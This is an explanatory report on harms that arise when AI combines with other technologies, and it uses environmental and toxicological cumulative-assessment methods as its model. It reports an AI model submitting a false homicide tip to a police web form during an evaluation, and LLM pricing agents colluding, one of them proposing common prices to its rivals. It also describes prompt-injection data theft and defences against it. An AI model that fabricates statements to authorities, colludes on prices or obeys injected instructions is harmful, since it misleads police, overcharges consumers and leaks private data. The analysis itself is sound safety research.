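# Assessing Harms That Appear Only When AI Combines with Other Deployed Technologies

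## How regulators assess cumulative effects, and how AI is assessed today

A combination harm is a harm from two or more technologies operating together that would not occur, or would be much smaller, if each operated without the others. In a hypothetical example, a household owns an AI assistant that reads incoming text messages aloud and a front-door lock that opens when someone inside the house tells it to. The assistant's maker has checked that it reads messages accurately, and the lock's maker has checked that it obeys voices in the hall and ignores voices in the street. But when both products are in the same hall, anyone who knows the family's phone number can open the door by texting "unlock the front door".

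Environmental regulators have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years, because pollutants and building projects that are each acceptable alone can do serious damage together. Their main tool is cumulative effects assessment, a procedure for estimating and judging the total change that many past, present and future actions cause in something people value, such as a fish stock. Whether all or part of that procedure could catch combination harms before AI systems cause them depends largely on how it works in practice and on what AI assessors examine now.

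### From single projects to cumulative effects

In an environmental impact assessment, a developer or public agency studies a project's likely effects on its surroundings before anyone builds it. The practice became law with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires a federal agency to write an environmental impact statement before it builds or permits a large project. The statement covers both good and bad effects. *FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for standard disclosures about AI services, lists its usual subjects as endangered species, air and water quality, cultural sites and the economy of local communities. Agencies must also reply formally to every comment they receive on the statement. According to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023), this duty opened up decisions that officials had tended to make among themselves. An agency may still approve a harmful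 project if it has described the harm properly, but citizens can sue if the study was poor.

Even an excellent study of one project can miss the damage that several projects cause together. Suppose no farm may draw more than 5 per cent of a stream's summer flow. Twelve farms that each draw 4 per cent all obey the rule, but together they take 48 per cent. Someone who assesses only the twelfth farm will correctly find that its withdrawal is small.

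*Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, an overview from the International Association for Impact Assessment, reports that in the early 1970s agencies processing many similar permits at once realised they had to consider each application together with the others. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversaw the US statute, first used the term "cumulative effects" in guidelines of 1973. Its binding rules, issued in 1978 and in effect from mid-1979, defined a cumulative impact as the effect of a proposed action on the environment when added to past, present and "reasonably foreseeable" future actions, no matter who takes them. A highway agency, for example, had to count the effects of a private company's logging nearby. The definition expressly covered "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

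The United States repealed those rules in 2025 and 2026, but other jurisdictions had already adopted the idea. The European Union included cumulative effects in its 1985 directive on environmental assessment, and Canada made their analysis compulsory in a statute that took effect in 1995. At first, assessors had no agreed sequence of steps to follow, and this was often the central issue when American litigants challenged impact statements over their treatment of cumulative effects in the 1990s. The US and Canadian authorities responded with guidance in the late 1990s, which IAIA describes as conceptually similar.

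### The standard steps

IAIA condenses national procedures into six steps. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (2018) covers much the same content in five steps, in a slightly different order. Suppose a company wants to dig a gravel mine beside a salmon river.

The assessors begin by choosing valued components, the things the assessment is meant to protect. Here these might be the salmon population and the drinking water of a town downstream. They start with what is at risk, rather than with the mine, because the same impact can do more harm in one place than in another. *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (Nelson, 2025) illustrates this with water. A regulator learns very little from the total volume withdrawn from a river system, since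 the same volume may be trivial in a large river and catastrophic in a small desert stream.

Canadian assessors narrow the list at this point. They first study the project in isolation and work out which effects would remain after the company has prevented those it can. Any valued component with a remaining effect goes forward to the cumulative stage, even if that effect is not significant in itself, and assessors should not leave one out because data are not readily available. The rule is sensible, because filtering for significance at the start would discard the small contributions that the procedure is meant to add up. But a project that has no effect on a valued component by itself will tend to drop out here, and the message reader in the opening example has no effect by itself on the security of the house.

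Assessors next set boundaries in space and time. Practitioners recommend fitting these to the valued component, so the mine's assessors would study the stretch of river that the salmon population uses, including the parts beyond the company's property. They would look far enough back to see how the population has changed and far enough ahead to cover the working life of the mine.

Within those boundaries, they list the other actions that affect the same fish: a dam built decades ago, a logging road under construction, and a housing estate the town has approved. They also gather data on the baseline (the condition against which they will measure change) and on any existing limit (the amount of change beyond which people judge the harm unacceptable).

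Assessors then analyze the joint effects. The Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency describes a simple aid in an appendix, which is to trace each source of change along a pathway to a receptor. For example, rain carries loose soil from the logging road onto the gravel where salmon lay their eggs, and silt from the mine settles there too. Assessors also draw up matrices of actions against components, or network diagrams, and build numerical models if they have enough data. Often they don't, and they estimate only the direction of the trend. IAIA's account emphasizes aggregating effects into an overall total. These general guides focus more on effects that accumulate than on cases in which one action changes the effect of another.

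Then someone must judge whether the total effect is significant. The Canadian guidance puts mitigation before this judgement, so that assessors consider the effects that would remain after the company has done what it can to reduce them. IAIA puts the judgement first and the remedies after it. In both, the last stage is managing the effects. Since the mine is only one of several causes, the remedy may require action from the dam's operator and the town as well, and a follow-up programme has to check whether the predictions were right. Practice has often fallen short of this, including in Canada.

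### The separate tradition for chemicals

Toxicologists use a different procedure with a similar name, cumulative risk assessment. It starts from a group of substances rather than a proposed project, and estimates the danger to people who take in several of them. For instance, US pesticide law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1996 to consider together the residues of pesticides that harm the body through the same mechanism. The reason is the same as in the stream example. A regulator can set a safe dose for each of ten substances without setting a limit for someone who takes in a safe dose of all ten.

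Chemical and project assessments rely on different kinds of evidence, however. A toxicologist can give one group of animals substance A, a second group substance B and a third group both, and compare the results. Nobody can observe the salmon river over the same years both with and without the dam. Chemical assessment has therefore gone further in defining and measuring joint effects, while project assessment has had to work out whose actions to include.

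The main difficulty in assessing chemicals is how many there are. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment* (2025), William Boyd of the University of California, Los Angeles, said that about 65,000 chemicals were already on the US market when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976. The law presumed them safe and required no tests. The EPA has taken decades to finish assessments of even prominent substances such as formaldehyde. Testing every combination was never feasible, since 65,000 substances form about 2.1 billion pairs. Boyd warned that adding a cumulative assessment to the existing quantitative one could make the delays worse, and suggested broad screening with simple triggers for early action.

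Cumulative impact assessment, the workshop's subject, is broader still. The EPA uses "cumulative impacts" to mean people's total exposure to chemical and non-chemical stressors, together with the effects on their health and quality of life. Assessors of cumulative impacts start with a community and accept residents' accounts as evidence alongside measurements.

### What AI assessors examine in 2026

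The most common AI assessment evaluates a single model before release. The developer tests what the model can do, such as finding security holes in software, and how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users, and publishes results in a document about that model. Companies build on these tests in safety frameworks that they apply to their own models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each describe capabilities that would make a model dangerous and link stronger safeguards to them.

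The public encounters an AI model as part of a deployment, which also includes the model's tools, permissions, users and setting. One model can have many thousands of deployments. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, find that auditors mostly test either the model in isolation or the finished application as a black box, and so learn little about how the application's parts affect one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, and the company's server attaches an intervention plan. Each part does roughly its job, yet a remark about a bad week becomes a formal report. A single firm could in principle inspect this chain, because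 it all happens inside one application, but no firm could do so in the case of the lock and the message reader.

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law on the subject, has two units. One is the AI system, which the Act sorts by use. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) describes the four tiers: prohibited uses such as social scoring; high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure; uses that require only telling people they are dealing with AI; and the rest, with few duties or none. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to maintain a documented process for managing the system's risks throughout its life, and the system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports a political agreement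 of 7 May 2026 to postpone many of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. At the time of writing, the agreement still awaited formal adoption.

The Act's other unit is the general-purpose model. It sorts these models by capability, using computing power as the main proxy. CADE's *EU AI Act faces complexity test* notes that providers of models above a threshold have extra duties on risk assessment and security. The Act sets this threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute.

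Parts of the Act do cover interactions with other products. Its definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, and the provider of a high-risk system must evaluate the risks of such misuse. But this duty covers only the provider's own system, and only if that system is high-risk. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that serious incidents can also arise in uses that the Act does not class as high-risk, or in systems built on models below the threshold, where model providers have limited obligations to help contain the damage. A message reader would probably fall into one of these groups. CERRE also observes that many firms now combine several models and services, which fits poorly with the Act's assumption of an orderly chain from model to product.

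Canada and China also assess one unit at a time, a project in Canada and a service in China. Every Canadian federal project that automates a decision about people must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Irigoyen and colleagues report that it has 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The score places the project on one of four levels, and projects at the highest level require outside review and yearly recertification. China requires a security evaluation of each generative AI service that could sway public opinion.

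Kaminski's *The Developing Law of AI* classifies most AI law as risk regulation, alongside food and drug law and environmental protection, and calls it light-touch. This light-touch kind of regulation typically starts from a decision to use the technology and assumes that its flaws can and should be fixed. This approach works best when the flaw is in the product under review.

### What AI policy has already borrowed

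The Canadian questionnaire's name suggests that it derives from environmental impact assessment. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, proposed "algorithmic impact statements" modeled on environmental impact statements. A police department that wanted crime-prediction software would have to compare the efficacy and likely discriminatory effects of all the available options, and then invite public comment. In the same year, the AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* extended the idea to public agencies in general and named environmental policy, privacy law and European data protection among its sources. In the full version of that proposal, by Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), an agency starts by defining the "automated decision system" under review. The proposal lists drawing boundaries around systems as a challenge.

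Later papers drew on other parts of environmental law. Smuha's *Beyond the individual* (2021) looked to it for ways to address harm to society at large, and proposed mandatory impact assessments, public monitoring of AI's effects, and rights to information and to a court hearing that do not depend on proof of personal injury. In *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue that an environmental assessment holds a developer accountable because the public can sue the regulator if the assessment is poor, and that people harmed by algorithms mostly lack the legal standing to do the same.

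These proposals adopted the statement and the procedure around it. Questions about combined effects came from a different source. The *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) has assessors consider whether a system could add to wider harm alongside others like it, an idea taken from guidance on human rights impact assessment. For example, one customer-service chatbot may displace few workers, but its spread across a sector may displace many.

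In 2026 several papers made cumulative harm their main subject, most of them using models from outside environmental law. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules miss the combined effect of many individually lawful design decisions, and cites medicines, food additives and finance as fields where regulators assess such risks in advance. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws on studies of social media to argue that a long run of acceptable answers can still move a user in a harmful direction. *The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) takes its cumulative method directly from environmental regulation, treating low-risk AI systems as contaminants whose effects on the mind may add up or reinforce one another.

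## What counts as a harm that appears only in combination

The 2026 papers on cumulative harm cover quite different problems, such as a long run of acceptable chatbot answers that sways one user and a front door that opens in response to a text message. An assessor would look for these in different ways. To look for combination harms, an assessor needs a test that separates them from other harms and some idea of the forms they take.

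### The removal test

The simplest test is to remove only one component and see whether the harm disappears or shrinks. If the family with the voice-operated lock gets rid of the AI assistant, a text message can no longer open the door. If they keep the assistant but replace the lock with one that needs a key, the assistant will still read a stranger's message aloud, but the door will stay shut. Since removing either the assistant or the voice-operated lock prevents the harm, the harm appears only when the two are combined.

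The assessor has to decide what would replace the missing component. If a fuel station switches off its pricing software, a manager will set the prices by hand, so the useful comparison is with the manager's prices. The assessor also has to consider substitutes that are already available, because removing one brand of camera achieves little if everyone carries another.

With more than two components, removing only one can give the wrong answer. Removing any one of the twelve farms on the stream lowers the total taken from 48 to 44 per cent of the summer flow, which hardly helps the fish, so an assessor who tried each farm in turn would conclude that none of them mattered. It helps to also keep one farm and remove the other eleven, which shows that any farm alone takes 4 per cent, too little to harm the fish. In symbols, if H(S) is the harm that a set S of components causes together, a combination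 harm is one where H(S) is much greater than H({i}) for every component i in S, though how much greater is a matter of judgement.

Harms that appear only in combination overlap with what the AI literature calls emergent behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent if it arises from the interaction of the components and nobody could deduce it from how the components behave separately. A combination harm need not be emergent in this sense. Anyone who read the manuals for the lock and the assistant could predict the open door, but nobody is responsible for reading both.

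*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) assesses systemic risk by the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and the complexity that lets failures spread. One unlocked house is a combination harm, but it is not systemic by that standard. The paper also treats the failure of a single model that hundreds of applications depend on as systemic. Each application is a separate deployment, so a fault in that one model can be a combination harm if it does its damage through many of them at once.

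### Four ways to combine

In the simplest case, each deployment does a little of the same harm and these harms add up, as with the farms. The consequences can still be abrupt. For example, fish that survive when a stream loses 40 per cent of its water may die when it loses 50 per cent.

In a true interaction, one component changes what another does. For example, the effect of a program that a shop uses to track its neighbour's prices depends on whether the neighbour uses one too. To recognise an interaction, an assessor first needs to predict what the two components would do together if neither affected the other. Toxicologists have more than one formula for this.

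Correlated failure occurs when similar systems go wrong on the same cases. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them reject a particular qualified applicant is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all make the same mistakes, it is 20 per cent. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same either way, but in the second case all ten employers reject the same people. Removing one program would not reveal this, since the other nine would still reject them. The assessor has to compare the programs with equally inaccurate ones that make different mistakes.

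In an enabling combination, each component supplies something the others lack, as the lock and the assistant do. This is an extreme form of interaction, in which no component does any of the harm alone. It deserves separate treatment because a procedure that screens components by their individual effects, like the Canadian one, will discard all of them. It is also the easiest kind to stop, because removing any essential component is enough.

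### Is every AI harm a combination harm?

A sceptic can object that the removal test includes almost every harm AI has done, so it doesn't help anyone decide what to assess. A chatbot needs a network, a data centre, a power supply and a screen to give bad medical advice. Removing any of these would prevent the harm, so the bad advice passes the test. Lawyers have the same difficulty when they ask what caused a fire, because every fire needs oxygen.

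One reply is to count the harm only if each component would pass a competent assessment in the setting its maker assumed. This excludes the medical advice case, because the network and the screen would pass but an assessor who put medical questions to the chatbot would catch the wrong answers. The lock and the assistant would both pass, so that case is not excluded.

However, a maker can assume a conveniently narrow setting, such as a house where no other device ever speaks, so the condition must require a reasonable one. What is reasonable depends on which other products the maker should have expected. The condition must also concern the harm in question. If the assistant mispronounces one name in ten, it may fail a quality test, but that defect has nothing to do with the open door. And if a faulty component does some harm alone and far more in combination, only the extra harm is attributable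 to the combination.

A deeper difficulty is that the meaning of "competent" changes over time. After a few burglaries, any competent tester of voice-operated locks will try a loudspeaker, and a lock that opens will count as having an ordinary product defect. The category is meant to pick out harms that current assessments miss, so it should shrink as assessments improve. An assessor can keep it stable enough for practical use by judging each component against the standards in force when it went on sale.

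An incident from July 2026 is a harder case. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), one page was about an unsolved killing and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records,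 marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

The false tip passes the removal test because, without live web access, the model would have filled in an imitation form and no police website would have received the text. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

It is less clear that each component would have passed a competent assessment. The police form probably would have, since its purpose is to take tips from the public and the false tip never reached an investigator. The evaluation is more doubtful. According to Bot Mutiny, its instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things or sending anything destructive, but left it free to submit other forms. Randomly selected webpages will sooner or later include forms that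 go to a hospital, a court or the police, and a competent reviewer should have noticed that the instructions didn't rule these out.

The case is better described as a poorly assessed deployment than as a combination harm. Anthropic chose the model, the tools and the permissions, and a review of its own evaluation could have covered them all without any knowledge of the police department's systems. The case can be classed as a combination harm if the components are divided more finely, so that the model and its web connection are assessed separately. In an offline test, writing plausible content for a practice form is what the task requires, and Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude seemed to be producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The model and the web connection would then each pass, although together they send a false statement to the police.

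### How often it happens

Nobody knows how common combination harms are. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of over 1,200 incidents, into six mechanisms. The closest to combination harm is "integration harm", an unintended consequence of deploying a system in a particular context, but the context need not include another technology. Hoffmann warns that the database depends on journalists and so probably underrepresents unspectacular mechanisms like this one. It also misses harms that do not occur as separate incidents, such as drivers paying a few cents too much for petrol. The evidence therefore comes from individual cases and experiments, and its quality varies widely.

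### Accumulation: robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained in a blog post that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but requests spiked, the answers were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

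A test of one car at one dark junction would have shown it behaving cautiously, requesting help and soon receiving it. The harm came from the number of requests. Suppose the remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. If 40 arrive each minute, no car waits long, but if 60 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute and reaches 600 after an hour. The case also involves correlated failure, because the cars ran similar software and met the same outage at the same time.

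City officials emphasised the effects on everyone else. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars off the streets, and Waymo suspended its service. At a hearing in March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, complained that police officers and firefighters were having to move stalled robotaxis themselves.

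The evidence on why the cars stopped is fairly good. Waymo's explanation is an admission against its own interest, and the company changed its software to give the cars information about outages. But the explanation rests on Waymo's own records. Human drivers also struggled with the lights out, and neither account separates the delay the taxis caused from the delay that would have happened anyway.

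### Interaction: pricing software at fuel stations

German fuel stations provide better evidence because some local markets had the same kind of software at every station, others at only one, and others at none. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses this variation to study how margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost, changed after such software became widely available in 2017.

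The researchers had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from how each station set its prices. Software changes prices more often than a manager does and reacts faster to rivals. For each station, they looked for a structural break, a date on which several measures of this behaviour changed abruptly. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software came onto the market.

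Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and one might do so because its local market is already changing. In a simple comparison, the effects of that change would look like effects of the software. The team therefore used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a source of variation that affects whether a station adopts but should not otherwise be connected to its local conditions.

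Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if all of them adopted. A 2020 working-paper version put the increase in two-station markets at about 28 per cent, though the team revised the analysis before publication. That version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other.

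A test of one program alone would have found nothing wrong. Stations without a competitor are the closest thing to such a test in the data, and their margins did not change. The causal evidence is strong for a study that could not assign the software at random, but a headquarters that buys pricing software may change its commercial strategy at the same time. The data also do not show how the programs came to charge more. They may have learned from each other's reactions, or a common supplier may have played a part. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a shorter article by two members of the team, discusses possible collusion among the "spokes", the firms that adopt the same software.

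Experiments with language models remove the uncertainty about who adopted what, but they use artificial markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first released in 2024 and since revised), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices in a simulated market. A model with no competitor found a price close to the most profitable one, which a developer would count as a success. Two models competing with each other soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose above that level.

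More recent work suggests that the effect depends on which agents are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that similar agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level, but only 10 per cent when some were more patient than others and 7 per cent when they had unequal access to data. Adding more competitors also broke up the collusion, while pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not. In a simulation by the company Andon Labs in February 2026, several agents ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and raised its own when they agreed. This was a single run, whereas the other two studies repeated their experiments under controlled changes. None of the three shows how often AI agents raise prices in real shops.

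### Correlated failure: models that make the same mistakes

An ordinary test of a language model measures how often the model is wrong, but not whether other models are wrong on the same questions. The example of the ten employers shows how much this overlap can matter.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But the larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

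Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. The agreement still harms an applicant whom ten models reject for the same bad reason. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone, and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They see this as a safety problem because developers increasingly use one model to check another's work, and a checker that tends to make the same mistakes will miss them.

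The correlation is well established for the models in these studies, though newer models have replaced most of them. If the correlation has kept rising with capability, the newer models' errors are more alike. There is much less evidence of actual harm. Kim and colleagues modelled the effect on a hiring market but did not track real applicants through employers' systems. Hacker and colleagues describe a similar possible failure in finance, where institutions with similarly trained models could all sell at once, but they do not measure it.

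### Enabling combinations: smart glasses and leaking agents

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated a system called I-XRAY that identified strangers in the street. Meta's camera glasses supplied video, a public face-search engine found other photographs of the same face, and a language model worked out the person's name from the pages where those photographs appeared. Public directories then supplied details such as a home address. The students did not release their code.

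Without the face search, the system cannot identify anyone from their appearance, but without the language model, somebody could still read the pages, though more slowly. Meta said at the time that its glasses had no facial recognition and that the students' software would work with photographs from any camera. That is true, so the glasses contribute secrecy and convenience, not the ability to identify people. Separate tests would have found that the glasses have a camera with a light that shows when it is recording, and that the language model summarises web pages well. The face-search engine might have failed a privacy assessment on its own, in which case the combination added only speed and secrecy.

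The demonstration shows that the combination works, but not whether or how often stalkers use it. Later events have mostly made the combination easier to use. In October 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was selling a modification, for about $60, that disabled the glasses' recording light, a safeguard that any test of the glasses would have relied on. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add facial recognition to the glasses itself, under the internal name "Name Tag". If a single company sells all the parts, the combination becomes one product and an ordinary product assessment can cover it, though the harm is not necessarily less likely.

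The causal evidence is clearest for AI agents that leak data, because an engineer can switch off one part of the agent and test whether it still leaks. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, such as its owner's email. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page or message. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison described a "lethal trifecta": an agent that holds private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. A stranger can use hidden instructions to make such an agent send them the data. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this theft.

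Meta turned this reasoning into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule does not guarantee safety, because an agent without access to private data can still do damage if a stranger's text can make it delete files.

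The alternative is to make the model itself resist hostile instructions, but that has proved difficult. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, defeated twelve published defences, most of them in over 90 per cent of attempts. A test of the model alone might show that it sometimes obeys instructions in a stranger's text, but not how much harm would follow, because that depends on what data and tools the deployer later connects.

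If one company assembles the whole agent, a leak is a fault in a single deployment, like the police tip, and a competent reviewer in 2026 should find it. Finding a leak is harder when agents belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. They argue that the further an agent moves from the first setting, the more its safety depends on controls that its own organisation cannot apply. Suppose one firm's agent reads untrusted text and holds customer records, but can send messages only to a trusted partner's agent. The partner's agent holds no records of its own, but it accepts those messages and can email anyone. If the first firm treats the link to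 its partner as internal, each agent has only two of the three properties, but together they have all three.

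## Interaction: when joint effects differ from the sum

The two firms' agents obviously interact, since neither can leak the customer records alone. Interaction is harder to identify when each component already does some harm by itself. Two leaking taps waste more water than one, yet neither makes the other leak faster. Such components interact if their joint effect differs from the no-interaction prediction, which toxicologists call the reference model. A joint effect above the prediction is synergy, and one below it is antagonism.

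### Adding effects and adding doses

The simplest prediction of a joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, but this counts a failure twice if each component would have caused it on its own. If two components each make 40 per cent of a shop's deliveries fail, the sum is 80 per cent, but at 60 per cent each it would be 120 per cent, which is impossible.

In 1939 Chester Bliss avoided the double counting by treating each cause as a separate matter of chance. A delivery arrives only if it escapes every cause. If E₁ is the fraction that component 1 spoils alone, E₂ the fraction that component 2 spoils alone, and so on up to Eₙ for the last of n components, the predicted joint fraction is

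E = 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂)…(1 − Eₙ)

Toxicologists call this independent action. With the two components above, 60 per cent of deliveries avoid the first cause of failure and 60 per cent of those also avoid the second, so 36 per cent arrive and 64 per cent fail.

Now suppose that 70 per cent of deliveries fail in a test with both components. That is antagonism compared with the sum, which predicts 80 per cent, but synergy compared with independent action, which predicts 64 per cent. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim of synergy unless they know which prediction was used.

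Loewe and Muischnek had proposed another method in 1926, which adds doses instead of effects. As Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, explains, they treated the chemicals in a mixture as if they were dilutions of one another. The toxicologist first picks an effect, such as the death of half the animals in a test. ECᵢ is the concentration of chemical i that produces this effect by itself, and cᵢ is its concentration in the mixture. If the chemicals don't interact, the mixture should produce the chosen effect when

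c₁/EC₁ + c₂/EC₂ + … + cₙ/ECₙ = 1

If 10 milligrams per litre of chemical A or 40 of chemical B kills half the animals, then under concentration addition (also called dose addition) a mixture of 5 of A and 20 of B should also kill half, because 5/10 + 20/40 = 1. If 2 of A and 8 of B are enough, the sum is only 0.4, and the mixture is two and a half times as potent as predicted.

In theory, concentration addition suits chemicals that act on the same target in the body, and independent action suits those that act on different ones. Cedergreen reports that concentration addition works well for both. Concentration addition usually predicts a slightly larger effect, so it is more cautious. It also needs only one figure for each chemical, whereas independent action requires knowing how much harm each chemical does at its exact dose in the mixture. Regulators who consider mixtures at all mostly use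 concentration addition.

### Harmless doses that do harm together

Ten exposures that each harm 1 per cent of people will together harm about 9.6 per cent under independent action, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096. A regulator with a limit of 5 per cent would approve each of them. But if each exposure harms nobody, independent action predicts that any number of them will harm nobody.

Concentration addition can instead predict harm from a mixture of chemicals that are each harmless alone. If ten chemicals attack the same target, and each is present at a fifth of the concentration at which it starts to do damage, the ten fractions add up to 2, so the mixture is at twice the harmful level.

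In *Something from "Nothing"* (2002), Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp mixed eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, and applied them to yeast cells engineered to respond to oestrogen. Each chemical's concentration was too low to have a detectable effect alone, but the mixture had a substantial one. Concentration addition closely predicted the size of the effect, while independent action and the plain sum of effects both predicted a much smaller effect. The chemicals behaved like eight small doses of one substance, so they need not have interacted.

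*An Overview of Literature Topics Related to Current Concepts* (Fox, Brewer and Martin, 2017) describes similar results for chemicals that disrupt male sex hormones. The combined damage again matched the prediction from dose addition and exceeded the prediction from independent action, even though the chemicals worked through several different mechanisms, which ought to favour independent action.

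### How often researchers find synergy

Cedergreen's 2014 review covers pesticides, metals and antifouling chemicals, which keep algae and barnacles off boat hulls. Using concentration addition as the baseline, she counted a mixture as synergistic only if the concentration predicted to produce a given effect was more than twice the concentration that actually did. She chose a factor of two because researchers often cannot reproduce smaller deviations. By this standard, 7 per cent of 194 pesticide pairs, 3 per cent of metal pairs and 26 per cent of 103 antifouling pairs were synergistic. The predicted and actual concentrations rarely differed by more than a factor of ten. These rates may be too high for chemicals in general, because researchers often choose pairs they already suspect of synergy.

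Ecologists report synergy far more often. In 2008 Crain and colleagues reviewed 170 experiments on pairs of stressors in seas and coastal waters, such as warming, pollution and extra nutrients, and classified 36 per cent as synergistic. In *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015) objected to how the review treated stressors that work in opposite directions. If nutrients alone raise a plant's growth by one unit and sediment alone lowers it by one, the sum is zero. If growth falls by half a unit when both are present, Crain and colleagues would call this synergy, because the result is below zero. But the plant grows more than it would with sediment alone, so the nutrients have reduced the harm from the sediment.

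Piggott and colleagues reclassified eleven such cases as antagonism. After this and some smaller changes, 31 per cent of the same 170 experiments were synergistic, 43 per cent antagonistic and 26 per cent additive. They also found four experiments in which each stressor alone raised the measured response and the two together lowered it. A screen for individual harm, like the Canadian one, would have dropped those pairs.

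*A meta-analysis of multiple stressors on seagrasses* (Stockbridge, Jones and Gillanders, 2020) classified 201 combinations of stressors and found 115 additive, 73 synergistic and 13 antagonistic. It counted a combination as additive whenever the data could not rule out a zero interaction. Since 81 per cent of the studies had a sample size below five, some of those 115 combinations may have interactions that the experiments were too small to detect.

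*Quantifying synergistic interactions* (Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg, 2023) reports the highest rate. It covers 1,064 experiments in which insects and other arthropods faced both a chemical, usually an insecticide, and a parasite, usually a fungus or a worm. In 77 per cent of the combinations, more animals died than independent action predicted. On average, mortality was 13 percentage points above the prediction.

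In practice, people who assess cumulative effects mostly leave out interactions. In *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects*, Murray, Dunham and colleagues (2025) examined 30 projects that assessed cumulative effects in or around marine protected areas, often by adding up pressures on a map. In 76.6 per cent of the projects, the assessors considered only additive effects. Stockbridge and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that researchers had assumed additive effects in 35 of 40 studies of cumulative impacts.

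### Why the rates disagree

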